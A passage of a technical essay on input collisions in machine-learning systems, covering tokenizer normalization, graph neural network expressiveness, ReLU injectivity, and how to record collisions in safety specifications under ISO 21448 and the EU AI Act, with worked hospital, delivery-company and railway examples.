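The spread of the differences was 0.245 electronvolts. If two molecules differ by that much and a model cannot tell them apart, its prediction for one of them must be wrong by at least 0.12 electronvolts, or nearly 3 kcal/mol. The second row also shows that an input can separate all the pairs and still be hard to learn from.

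Working with every pair of neighbours takes a lot of computation. Dym and colleagues avoid this with a message-passing network that stores information only for single atoms. Each atom forms two direction vectors from weighted sums of the atoms' positions. The network uses these vectors and their cross product as three axes and records where every other atom lies along them. The two vectors cannot define three axes if they line up. Dym and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable only for highly symmetrical arrangements, such as regular polygons and the corners of a cube, and that the network can still tell those arrangements apart. They have so far tested the network only on small artificial problems.

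Nigam, Smidt and Dusson (2026) change the input instead. In *Machine learning electronic structure and atomistic properties from the external potential*, they describe a molecule by a matrix of the electrical attraction that its nuclei exert on electrons. Multiplying the matrix by itself combines information from different atoms, which separates the compass pair even at the lowest angular detail. They also find that any finite angular limit leaves some matrix entries the same for different arrangements.

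Other current models don't build in rotational symmetry. *Efficient Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026) lists two, Orb-v3 and PET, that receive information about the directions of neighbouring atoms and learn from training that rotating a molecule doesn't change its energy. This removes one cause of collisions, but a model may now give the same molecule different energies in different orientations. In the tests of *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials* (2026), models with built-in rotational symmetry scored above 0.98 for it, and mostly 1.000, while the PET and Orb models scored close to zero. The suggested remedy is to add rotated copies of the training structures and repeat the test.

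## Writing collisions into a safety specification

An engineer who finds a collision has to tell the people who will run and update the system. The natural place for this is the safety specification, which describes what the system must do, where people may use it and what could go wrong.

### What existing rules require

The standard that best fits input collisions is ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). It covers vehicles that behave dangerously even though nothing in them is broken. An older standard, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) explains that ISO 26262 doesn't adequately cover the shortcomings of AI components, while ISO 21448 explicitly includes them.

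In ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022), a performance insufficiency is a "limitation of the technical capability", such as a sensor's limited range, that contributes to dangerous behaviour once a triggering condition activates it. A triggering condition is a "specific condition of a scenario" that sets off the system's reaction. Suppose a car shrinks its camera images so much that distant signs for 30 and 80 km/h produce the same pixels, and the car reads both as 80. The shrinking is the performance insufficiency, and a distant 30 sign is the triggering condition.

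ISO 21448 doesn't cover cybersecurity threats and refers to ISO/SAE 21434 for them. A collision may belong under both standards, because an ordinary road sign can trigger it by chance and an attacker can trigger it on purpose.

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), or ISO/PAS 8800, extends this approach to AI. It sets few detailed requirements and mainly helps engineers argue, project by project, that the AI in a vehicle is safe. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), engineers should derive safety requirements partly from a definition of the input space, the range of inputs the system has to handle. A collision class would fit in that definition. But ISO says ISO/PAS 8800 doesn't focus on the details of particular methods such as deep neural networks, so it probably doesn't give advice on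 tokenizers. ISO marked it for revision in February 2026.

*I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) finds the solutions in both documents incomplete for language models in vehicles. It examines gaps related to value alignment and slow responses, but not input collisions.

The EU's AI Act applies to many more industries. Its Article 13 requires providers of high-risk systems to supply instructions for use. According to the European Commission's *Article 13*, a page of its online guide to the Act, the instructions must give the expected accuracy and "any known and foreseeable circumstances" that may affect it. When appropriate, they must also specify the input data. A collision that the provider has proved is a known circumstance, so it should be in the instructions if it still lowers accuracy.

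The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to "errors, faults or inconsistencies" and to withstand attacks that include "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) interprets these duties as resilience against disruptions of performance. A collision is hardly a disruption, since it affects ordinary inputs in normal use. But the article also requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which a collision can reduce, and an attacker who exploits a collision is using an input designed to cause a mistake.

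Neither article mentions merged inputs, and neither do the definitions in ISO 21448 or the section headings of ISO/PAS 8800.

Providers have some time to prepare. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), which its research service updated in October 2026, gives two postponed dates for high-risk systems. The rules apply from December 2, 2027 to uses listed in the Act, which the National Law Review says include hiring, education and credit assessment. They apply from August 2, 2028 to AI in products already covered by their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

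The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, attributes part of the burden on companies to late technical standards. By October 2026, only one of the planned standards, on quality management, had been published. Work on the accuracy standard, which DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* lists as a project, began that August. For now, providers have to decide for themselves how to document a collision.

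### A proposed format

The format below is a proposal and not part of any of these rules. Each collision gets one entry with nine fields:

- Stage: the earliest stage at which the inputs become identical.
- Class rule: which inputs that stage merges, in terms precise enough for a program to apply.
- Membership test: a check on the original input, with its cost and its false alarms.
- Example pair: two inputs that collide and need different responses.
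- Acceptable responses: those for each input in the pair, and any that suits both.
- Error floor: the worst case and, if the frequencies are known, the average.
- Frequency: how often members occur, and whether an attacker can choose them.
- Response: what the team has decided to do.
- Software version: every component on which the entry depends.

As a first example, suppose a hospital uses a language model to read laboratory reports and flag samples with more than 10,000 bacteria per millilitre. The model's tokenizer applies NFKC. The hospital has searched 20,000 old reports in their original form and found 300 counts of 10⁵ and 3 counts of 105. (The frequencies, timings and version numbers in both entries are invented.)

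| Field | Entry for "10⁵" and "105" |
|---|---|
| Stage | Normalization, in the model's tokenizer |
| Class rule | Two reports belong to one class if NFKC turns them into the same text |
| Membership test | Look in the original text for a superscript, subscript or fraction character directly after a digit. This takes one pass through the text and also finds footnote marks |
| Example pair | "Count: 10⁵ per ml" and "Count: 105 per ml" |
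| Acceptable responses | Flag the first and don't flag the second. Referring the report to a technician suits both |
| Error floor | Without referral, at least 50% failures on one of the two counts, and 1% on average. With referral, zero |
| Frequency | 303 in 20,000 reports. Outsiders can't submit reports |
| Response | Before normalization, write powers of ten with a caret, so that "10⁵" becomes "10^5". Refer any other report that the test finds to a technician |
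| Software version | Report reader 2.3, tokenizer file with checksum 9c41e7 |

The average floor of 1% is the error of a model that flags every "105" and so misclassifies only the 3 samples that really contain 105 bacteria per millilitre. A model that reads "105" literally flags none of them and misclassifies the other 300, or 99% of the class. The floor is only the lowest average error possible, so the team should also measure what the model does with the example pair.

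The caret is only for powers of ten, because a superscript can also be a footnote mark. "105²" may mean 105 with a reference to footnote 2, and rewriting it as "105^2" would change the value to 11,025.

An exponent can also be lost before the tokenizer runs, which this entry doesn't cover. In many PDF and word-processor files, the exponent is an ordinary 5 drawn smaller and higher, so extracting the text gives "105" and the membership test finds nothing. The hospital needs a second entry for text extraction, with a test that checks the size and position of each character.

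The other example is a delivery company that uses a message-passing network to decide whether a draft plan has any valid roster, and drops the plan if the answer is no. An exact solver can also check this, but takes half an hour per plan on average.

| Field | Entry for foldable integer programs |
|---|---|
| Stage | The network's message-passing layers |
| Class rule | Two plans belong to one class if color refinement gives them the same number of variables and constraints of each color, after as many rounds as the network has layers |
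| Membership test | Run color refinement for one round fewer than the network has layers. If two variables or two constraints share a color, treat the plan as a member. This takes about one second, and some plans that it finds collide with no other |
| Example pair | Six drivers whose shared vans link them in one ring of six, and six drivers whose vans link them in two rings of three |
| Acceptable responses | "A roster exists" for the first and "no roster exists" for the second. Asking the solver suits both |
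| Error floor | Without the solver, at least 50% failures on one of the two plans; the average is unknown. With the solver, zero |
| Frequency | The test finds 900 of last year's 4,000 plans. The company's own software writes the plans, so outsiders can't choose them |
| Response | Send every plan that the test finds to the solver |
| Software version | Graph builder 1.4, network 3.0 with six layers |

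The test stops one round early because the network's last layer has to record which neighbours each node has, and it can identify them only if they already have colors of their own. The entry names the graph builder because a new version of the builder may change which drivers share a color.

The average floor is unknown because the company has counted the 900 plans with repeated colors but not the pairs of plans that collide and need different answers. Reporting it as "unknown" is more useful than giving a figure based on the 900, since most of them may be harmless.

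### Choosing a response

Preserving the lost information upstream is the only response that removes the collision, and it allows training to help with any remaining errors. It is the obvious choice when the team controls the stage and the change is small, as with the caret. It is much harder when the stage is part of somebody else's model. For example, if the hospital removed NFKC from the tokenizer, the model would receive superscript characters that were absent from its training inputs.

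A single safe response to the whole class must be acceptable for every member. The system can give it without the original input, because it only has to recognize the merged form that all members share. The hospital could refer every count from 102 to 109 to a technician, because 10² to 10⁹ take those forms after normalization. Technicians would also have to check ordinary counts in that range, but few stopgaps would work better for a hospital that can't change the software in front of the model.

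Rejecting inputs before they reach the model works well when the sender can easily try again. A web form can display "Please write the count in full", but a car can't get a different road sign. The system only has to reject enough of the class that the remaining members share an acceptable response. For example, if the form rejects every count with an exponent, "105" can only mean 105, not 10⁵.

Sending members to another component, such as the exact solver, keeps the service running for everyone. That component must receive the original input and be able to tell the members apart. It is usually slower or more expensive than the model, since otherwise the team would use it for every input.

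Rejecting members and sending them elsewhere both depend on a membership test that is cheap, because the system has to run it on every input, before the stage that merges them. Let S be the solver's average time per plan, t the time for the test, and p the share of plans that the test finds. Ignoring the network's own time, which is short, each plan takes t + pS on average with the test and S if the company sends everything to the solver. The test therefore saves time only if

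t < (1 − p)S.

For the delivery company, p is 900/4,000, or 0.225, and S is 30 minutes, so the test can take up to 23 minutes and still save time. Color refinement takes a second. Last year's plans would have needed about 451 hours with the test, compared with 2,000 hours if every plan had gone to the solver.

A more exact test would flag only the plans that share their colors with a plan that has a different answer. But it would generally have to solve integer programs, so t would be about as large as S or larger and the network would save nothing. A test with a small t is better, even if it raises false alarms. Learned collisions are harder to test for, because there may be no simple rule for the class. The only test may then be to run a second model on every input.

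The remaining option is to accept the risk and give the reasons. ISO 21448 provides for this with acceptance criteria, which can be a maximum number of incidents per hour. If the hospital used the same tokenizer to sort comments about its cafeteria, it could reasonably accept the collision because exponents would almost never occur, a misread one would harm nobody, and no one would gain by sending one. The entry should name the person who accepted the risk and the changes that would require reconsidering the decision, such as using the same software for laboratory reports.

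Engineers who already work with ISO 21448 can put most of these choices under headings they know. The standard's clause on measures has sections on system modification, functional restrictions and handing over authority, which roughly match preserving the information, rejecting members and sending them elsewhere, respectively.

### Safeguards with the same collision

Article 15 suggests achieving robustness through redundancy, such as a backup system. Suppose the hospital adds a second model to check the first one's decisions. If each model independently missed 10% of high counts, together they would miss only 1%. But if both models receive normalized text, 10⁵ reaches both as "105", so no way of combining their outputs can lower the error floor.

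ISO 21448 calls an element's weakness a single-point functional insufficiency if it leads directly to dangerous behaviour, and a multiple-point functional insufficiency if it does so only in combination with weaknesses in other elements. If the checking model received the original text and could read exponents, the first model's collision would be a multiple-point insufficiency, because it would do harm only when the checker also failed. With a shared normalizer, the collision is a single-point insufficiency, even though the system diagram shows two models.

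Buying the second model from another company doesn't guarantee independence, because both companies may use the same tokenizer library with its default settings. An engineer should test each safeguard separately with the example pair and compare what it receives for the two inputs. The log and the screen on which a technician reviews referred reports need the same test. For the hospital, a short program that compares the count in the original file with 10,000 would be a better safeguard than a second language model behind the same normalizer.

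### Updates and repairs

A tokenizer update can make an entry in the specification false. Suppose the supplier releases a tokenizer that also deletes the caret and other punctuation marks classed as decorative. The hospital's software still rewrites "10⁵" as "10^5", but the tokenizer turns that into "105", so the collision returns while the specification still lists it as repaired.

The checksum in the entry guards against this. If the software won't start when the tokenizer file doesn't match, somebody has to review the entry before the new version goes live. The review should run the example pair through the complete system, including the repair. A tokenizer update should be reviewed as carefully as a new set of weights. ISO has a section on re-validation and re-approval after retraining, and Article 13 requires instructions to cover maintenance, including software updates.

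Even if an update gives the example pair different tokens, other members of the class may still collide. Unicode stores the superscripts 1, 2 and 3 in an older block of characters than the others, and a small vocabulary may contain only those three. A tokenizer with that vocabulary would separate "10²" from "102" but could still merge "10⁵" with "10⁷". After an update, the engineer therefore has to search for members of the class again as well as retest the pair.

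A repair can also remove an invariance that the system needs. If some of the hospital's laboratories send counts in full-width digits, dropping NFKC could fix the exponents but break those reports. Using a caret avoids this because full-width digits still become ordinary ones.

The delivery company would run a similar risk if it used random numbers to separate the two example plans, because the network's answer could then depend on the order of the drivers in a plan. A good way to catch such damage is to store a second pair with each entry, one that should stay merged. This pair could be "１０５" and "105" for the hospital, and one plan with its drivers listed in two orders for the company. A repair passes only if it separates the first pair and gives both inputs in the second pair the same answer.

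### Finding the model's actual operating domain

A safety specification normally describes the operating domain, the conditions under which the system should work, such as types of road and weather for a car. In *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?* (2024), a position paper for the safety conference SAFECOMP, Ryan and McDermid argue that such descriptions reflect how people divide up the world, whereas a neural network receives arrays of numbers. They show a picture in which an object detector labels street art on a building as a bus. Engineers who test only the variations that people find difficult, such as fog or rain, may become confident for the wrong reasons.

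They propose examining the trained model to find out where it actually works, and then using the gaps as input to the safety analysis. They would retrain the model only if a gap is dangerous enough and no other measure deals with it better. They say they don't know how feasible this is, and they expect difficulty translating a model's internal representations into terms that a safety engineer can use.

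Built-in collisions are the part of this programme that an engineer can carry out today, because comparing two lists of tokens requires no interpretation. The engineer lists the differences on which the correct response depends, writes a pair of inputs for each, and runs both through the system stage by stage. Before the repair, the hospital's results might begin like this:

| Difference | Pair | Result | What to do |
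|---|---|---|---|
| Powers of ten | "10⁵" and "105" | Same tokens | Write an entry |
| Width of the digits | "１０５" and "105" | Same tokens | Nothing, since the meaning is the same |
| Counts below a limit | "<10" and "10" | Different tokens | Test the model's answers |

The written domain may have included "counts in any standard notation". The first row shows that the model's actual domain leaves out exponents, so the hospital has to narrow the written domain or change the software. Ryan and McDermid's rule about retraining is easy to apply here, because retraining can't separate identical tokens.

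They also want engineers to monitor a running system for inputs outside its actual domain. The membership test can do this if it reads the original reports. Counting its hits each month would keep the frequency field up to date, and a sudden rise might mean a laboratory had changed its report format.

The list of differences is itself a human description of the world, which is a weakness in this procedure that Ryan and McDermid would recognize. An engineer can offset it by also working in the opposite direction. The program starts from the merging rule, here the several thousand characters that NFKC changes, and generates a colliding pair for each. A person who knows laboratory reports then reviews the pairs in groups of similar characters and decides which differences could matter. That search would find the superscripts even if nobody at the hospital had thought about exponents.

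## How complete a list of collisions can be

The hospital's program could go through every character that NFKC changes. The delivery company can't do the same for colliding plans, because there are infinitely many, but color refinement can determine whether any two plans collide. An engineer who writes "all known collisions" in a specification should therefore say which kind of catalogue it is:

- An example list contains pairs that somebody has found.
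- A decision rule takes any two inputs and determines whether they collide.
- A completeness proof shows that a stage has no collisions other than those already described.

A list of examples covers only the pairs someone has tried. A decision rule can check any pair for a collision, but someone still has to propose the pair. An engineer can say that a stage distinguishes all other inputs only with a proof that the list of collisions is complete.

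| Stage | Decision rule for a given pair | Completeness proof |
|---|---|---|
| Text normalization | Run the normalizer on both texts | Yes, because its tables are finite |
| Cutting to a length limit | Compare the parts that remain | Yes, because only the dropped part can differ |
| Transformer with learned absolute positions | Run the model on both texts | For almost all weights, in exact arithmetic |
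| Message passing, for all weights | Color refinement | For some graphs, such as those in which every node has its own color |
| Descriptors that count clusters of atoms | Count the clusters, if there aren't too many | Only in special cases, such as triangles around an atom with at most three neighbours |
| A trained ReLU layer | Run the layer on both inputs | Sometimes, but the time needed can be enormous |

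NFKC replaces characters according to a table, puts accents in a standard order and recombines letters with their accents. The table is finite but can describe infinitely many collisions, because a single entry applies to every text that contains the character. For example, the entry that replaces a superscript 5 with an ordinary 5 makes "10⁵" and "105" identical, along with any two longer texts that differ only in whether a 5 is superscript.

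For graphs, an engineer also has to check that two graphs with the same colors aren't the same graph with its nodes renumbered. Yu, Zeng and Ye (2026), in *FloydNet*, note that no known algorithm is guaranteed to do this in polynomial time, which grows no faster than a fixed power of the graph's size.

### Why a trained layer is hard to check

It is easy to test whether two given inputs collide in a trained network, but hard to prove that no pair does. Froese, Grillo and Skutella studied the second problem in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024), for a single layer of m ReLU units, each applied to a weighted sum of the layer's d inputs.

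They start from a criterion that Puthawala and colleagues published in 2022. The constant terms in the sums don't affect whether the layer is injective, so one can set them to zero. Each unit is then active on one side of a boundary through the origin, and these boundaries divide the input space into cells. The layer is injective if and only if every cell has d active units with linearly independent weights, meaning that none of these units' sums is a combination of the others.

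A layer with inputs x and y and the units ReLU(x), ReLU(−x), ReLU(y) and ReLU(−y) is injective because two independent units are active in each quadrant. Without ReLU(−y), only one unit is active where y is negative and x isn't zero, so the inputs (1, −1) and (1, −2) both give (1, 0, 0).

The criterion also sets a minimum width for a ReLU layer that keeps all inputs distinct. Such a layer must have d active units at every input, where d is the input dimension. Away from the boundaries, a unit that is active at x is inactive at −x, so the layer must have at least 2d units. A narrower layer maps some different inputs to the same output, and its weights determine which ones.

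With 2d or more units, one has to check the cells, whose number can grow exponentially. Froese and colleagues proved that deciding whether a layer is injective is coNP-complete, even if each unit uses only two of the inputs. In a coNP problem, every "no" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. Here, that proof is the list of units active in a faulty cell. "Complete" means that a polynomial-time algorithm for this problem would give one for every problem in coNP. Such an algorithm exists only if P = NP, an open question that most computer scientists expect to be answered "no".

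If a search finds a collision, the engineer can confirm it by running both inputs, but a search that runs out of time doesn't establish whether the layer is injective. The theorem concerns the worst case, so a particular layer may still be easy to check.

The paper also gives an algorithm that is fast when there are few inputs:

1. Start with the whole input space and an empty list of active units.
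2. Look for a point in the current region where every active unit's weights are a combination of those already on the list. If there is one and the list has fewer than d units, the layer isn't injective.
3. If there is no such point, the active sides of the remaining independent units cover the region. By Helly's theorem, a result in geometry, at most d + 1 of these units are enough to cover it.
4. Add each of these units to the list in turn, restrict the region to its active side, and repeat from step 2.

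Each round adds an independent unit, so for a layer with d inputs the search has at most d rounds and about (d + 1)ᵈ branches. For 5 inputs that is 7,776 branches, regardless of how many units the layer has. The earlier bound was mᵈ cells for m units, which is 10¹⁵ for 1,000 units and the same 5 inputs. But for 100 inputs the new bound exceeds 10²⁰⁰, and even a small photograph has thousands of inputs.

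Checking a deep network is at least as hard. A network can be injective even if one of its layers isn't, because each layer only has to separate the values that earlier layers produce. In the example above, if x and y come from an earlier ReLU layer, y is never negative, so the missing unit causes no collisions. Checking layers one at a time will therefore produce false alarms.

### BREC, a collection of hard graph pairs

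*An Empirical Study of Realized GNN Expressiveness* (Wang and Zhang, 2023) introduced BREC, a list of 400 example pairs of different graphs with 10 to 198 nodes. Color refinement can't separate any of the pairs. 3-WL is a stronger test that colors groups of three nodes instead of single nodes, and the last column of the table shows how many of the pairs it can separate.

| Family | Pairs | Construction | Separated by 3-WL |
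|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 60 | An exhaustive search for small graphs whose nodes don't all have the same number of neighbours | 60 |
| Regular | 140 | Graphs whose nodes all have the same number of neighbours, many of them highly symmetrical | 50 |
| Extension | 100 | Graphs from a comparison of four ways to strengthen message passing | 100 |
| CFI | 100 | A method of Cai, Fürer and Immerman that can defeat the test at any chosen level | 60 |

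Wang and Zhang train a separate network on each pair of graphs to push its outputs for the two graphs apart. They then renumber the nodes of both graphs many times and test whether the outputs differ consistently. As a control, they compare renumbered copies of a single graph. They count a pair as distinguished only if the network separates the pair but not the copies, because rounding errors could otherwise be mistaken for a real difference.

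The best neural network in the original study separated 70.2% of the pairs. *CLEARMIND* (2026) reports 70.0% for a network that receives extra information about distances in the graph. *Understanding Truncated Positional Encodings for Graph Neural Networks* (2026) reports totals between 51.25% and 52.5% for two other distance measures, with almost no benefit from additional layers. *On the Expressive Power of Implicit Line-Graph Higher-Order Weisfeiler–Leman* (2026) describes a procedure without training that separates all but 41 pairs, 40 of them from the CFI family.

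FloydNet, a network that stores a vector for every ordered group of k nodes, has the highest scores. It separates 67.5% of the pairs for k = 2, 95.0% for k = 3 and 99.8% (all but one) for k = 4. The computation in each layer grows as the number of nodes to the power k + 1. For the largest BREC graph, this means about 7.8 million combinations of nodes for k = 2 and 304 billion for k = 4.

Yu and colleagues proved that each version can separate only the pairs that a matching theoretical test separates. In the experiment, each version separated exactly those pairs. This is good evidence that a rule derived from the architecture can predict which graphs a network will confuse, although the networks used special settings for BREC, including 64-bit arithmetic.

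PPGN, the network with matrix multiplication from the section on graphs, matched its theoretical test less closely. Its design imitates 3-WL, which separates 270 pairs, but the trained networks separated only 233. All 37 pairs they failed to separate were in the CFI family. The architecture's theoretical limit doesn't explain these failures, so a list based on that limit would omit these pairs.

The CFI method can produce new pairs for any level of the test, so a network with a high score on BREC may still have many collisions. Researchers chose BREC's pairs for their difficulty, so a low score doesn't mean that a network often fails in practice. Similarly, the paper on line graphs points out that a method can't count a pattern, such as triangles, in all graphs if it can't separate two graphs with different counts of that pattern. Separating those two graphs doesn't prove that the method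 can count the pattern in all graphs.

A list of examples can also stop growing because nobody has found the next one. The list of colliding atomic arrangements, for instance, did not grow from 2020 until Domina and Ceriotti extended it in 2026.

A list of exact collisions also leaves out near-collisions. *Reconstructing local environments from concise atomistic representations* (2026) describes two arrangements of seven neighbours that differ by 2.1 ångströms, more than the length of a typical carbon–carbon bond. Their descriptors, which count clusters of up to four neighbours, differ by only about 0.000001. Describing distances more finely separates the two arrangements somewhat better, and using clusters of five neighbours distinguishes them.

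### The case for listing collisions in advance

An engineer can derive built-in collisions from the code before anyone trains the model. Because they hold for all weights, one analysis covers every later retraining and every product that uses the same stage. It also covers inputs too rare to appear in any test, such as a symbol that occurs once in a billion documents. Sampling can't replace this analysis. FloydNet matched its theoretical tests exactly, which shows that the predictions can be accurate for real networks.

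The main limitation is that a list of collisions includes only those from stages someone has analysed. The hospital's list covers only NFKC, so it misses the exponents lost in text extraction.

### The case against

A list made before training can't include learned collisions, and PPGN's 37 missing pairs show that there can be many of them. The list is still useful because it identifies the failures that retraining can't fix, but both kinds of collision do the user the same harm. The specification should therefore call such a list complete only for built-in collisions at the stages it names.

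A list of collisions can also go out of date when the software around a model changes. A company may replace its image library, or start deleting cache entries to save memory, without changing the model's weights. The team can generate the list again after each update, but only if it knows about the update. The supplier of a hosted model may not announce every change.

Stages also interact, so separate lists for each stage can miss collisions. Suppose a system applies NFKC and then lowercases the result. The list for NFKC pairs the full-width "Ｍ" with the ordinary "M", and the list for lowercasing pairs "M" with "m". Neither list pairs "Ｍ" with "m", but the system merges them, so a full-width "５ ＭＷ" becomes identical to "5 mw". Generating the list from the complete chain of preprocessing steps would catch such collisions. This is practical for text, but not for a chain that includes a large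 trained network.

The most serious objection is that nobody can know in advance which differences will matter. Suppose a laboratory starts marking repeated tests with circled numbers, so that "Sample ①" is the repeat of "Sample 1". NFKC turns the circled number into an ordinary 1, which makes the two labels identical. The engineer may have dismissed this pair a year earlier because circled numbers were only decoration then.

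It is best to record the harmless classes as well as the harmful ones. The normalizer's table already contained the pair ① and 1, so if the laboratory changes its notation, an engineer can review the known pairs again without searching for new ones. This works less well for graphs, because a decision rule applies only to pairs that someone has proposed. An engineer can generate some candidates by exchanging edges, as described earlier, but will miss others.

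Listing collisions in advance is worth doing for normalizers, tokenizers and size limits, because it takes little work and the list can be complete. For trained networks, testing is needed to estimate what the list leaves out.

### Estimating the risk from unseen classes

*A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Peleska, Brüning and colleagues, 2023) proposes such an estimate for cameras that detect obstacles in front of unstaffed freight trains. The simplest approach is to test the network on random labelled images and count the mistakes. About 370,000 images would give the error rate to within 0.001 with 99.9% confidence. But it is hard to argue that random images have exercised every part of the network.

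The testers first sort the images into equivalence classes. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) explains that two images belong to the same class if a continuous path of images connects them without changing the network's output. Each class is therefore part of a learned collision class. They then draw random images in batches, each large enough to include every known class at least once.

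The necessary batch size comes from the coupon collector's problem, which asks how many packets a person must buy to collect a full set of cards. If class i has probability pᵢ, the expected number of images is

E = ∫ [1 − Π(1 − e^(−pᵢx))] dx,

where the integral runs from zero to infinity and the product covers all classes. The rarest classes largely determine the result.

No suitable public collection of railway obstacles existed, so Peleska and colleagues illustrate the method with invented numbers. They assume 10 types of obstacle, with at most two on the track at once, which gives 10 + 45 = 55 combinations. With three classes per combination, there are 165 classes of missed obstacles and 165 of false alarms. Each group has a total probability of 2%, or about 0.00012 per class. The formula gives an average of 52,617 images per batch, but some batches would need more, so they use five batches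 of 90,000. The estimated rate of missed obstacles is 2%, with an upper limit of about 2.1% at 99.9% confidence.

To estimate the risk from a class that never appeared, they add an imaginary class with probability p and multiply all the other probabilities by 1 − p. They then simulate the five batches for different values of p. At p = 0.0001, every simulated batch contains the imaginary class, but at p = 0.00001, one of the five does not. They conclude that a class missing from the real test has a probability of at most 0.00001.

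A direct calculation supports this figure. The chance that none of n independent images belongs to a class of probability p is about e^(−pn). For p = 0.00001 and n = 450,000, this is 1.1%, so the limit holds with about 99% confidence. For 99.9% confidence, the limit rises to ln(1000)/450,000, or about 0.000015. The same limit applies to all unseen classes together, and it depends only on the number of images.

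The estimate rests on three assumptions:

- The test images are independent and come from the same distribution as the images in use. If the collection contains no fallen power lines, a larger sample from it won't reveal how the network handles them.
- The testers notice when an image belongs to no known class.
- No attacker chooses inputs to cause a failure.

### When several detectors share a collision

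Whether a limit of 0.00001 is low enough depends on the rest of the system. Gleirscher and colleagues aim for fewer than 10⁻⁷ undetected obstacles per hour. They combine three detection modules, each with one neural network and one conventional image-processing program, and the train brakes if the modules disagree. If each network and each program misses 4% of obstacles, a module misses 0.16%. With two obstacles a day and fully independent modules, the rate is

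(2/24) × 0.0016³ ≈ 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour,

which is well below the target.

The calculation fails if the modules share a collision. Suppose they all shrink their images with the same routine, which erases a fraction q of obstacles, such as thin cables. All the modules then classify the track as clear, and the rate is at least q/12 per hour. To meet the target, q must be at most 0.0000012. To show this with 99.9% confidence by testing, the engineers would need about 5.8 million images of obstacles without any such failure. They could instead read the shrinking code and calculate the thinnest cable that it preserves.

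The same formula works for smaller projects. Suppose someone at the hospital compares all 20,000 old reports with their normalized versions and finds no harmful change except the lost exponents. With 95% confidence, other harmful changes affect at most ln(20)/20,000 of reports, or about 1 in 6,700. If the hospital processes 1,000 reports a day, that could still be about one affected report a week.
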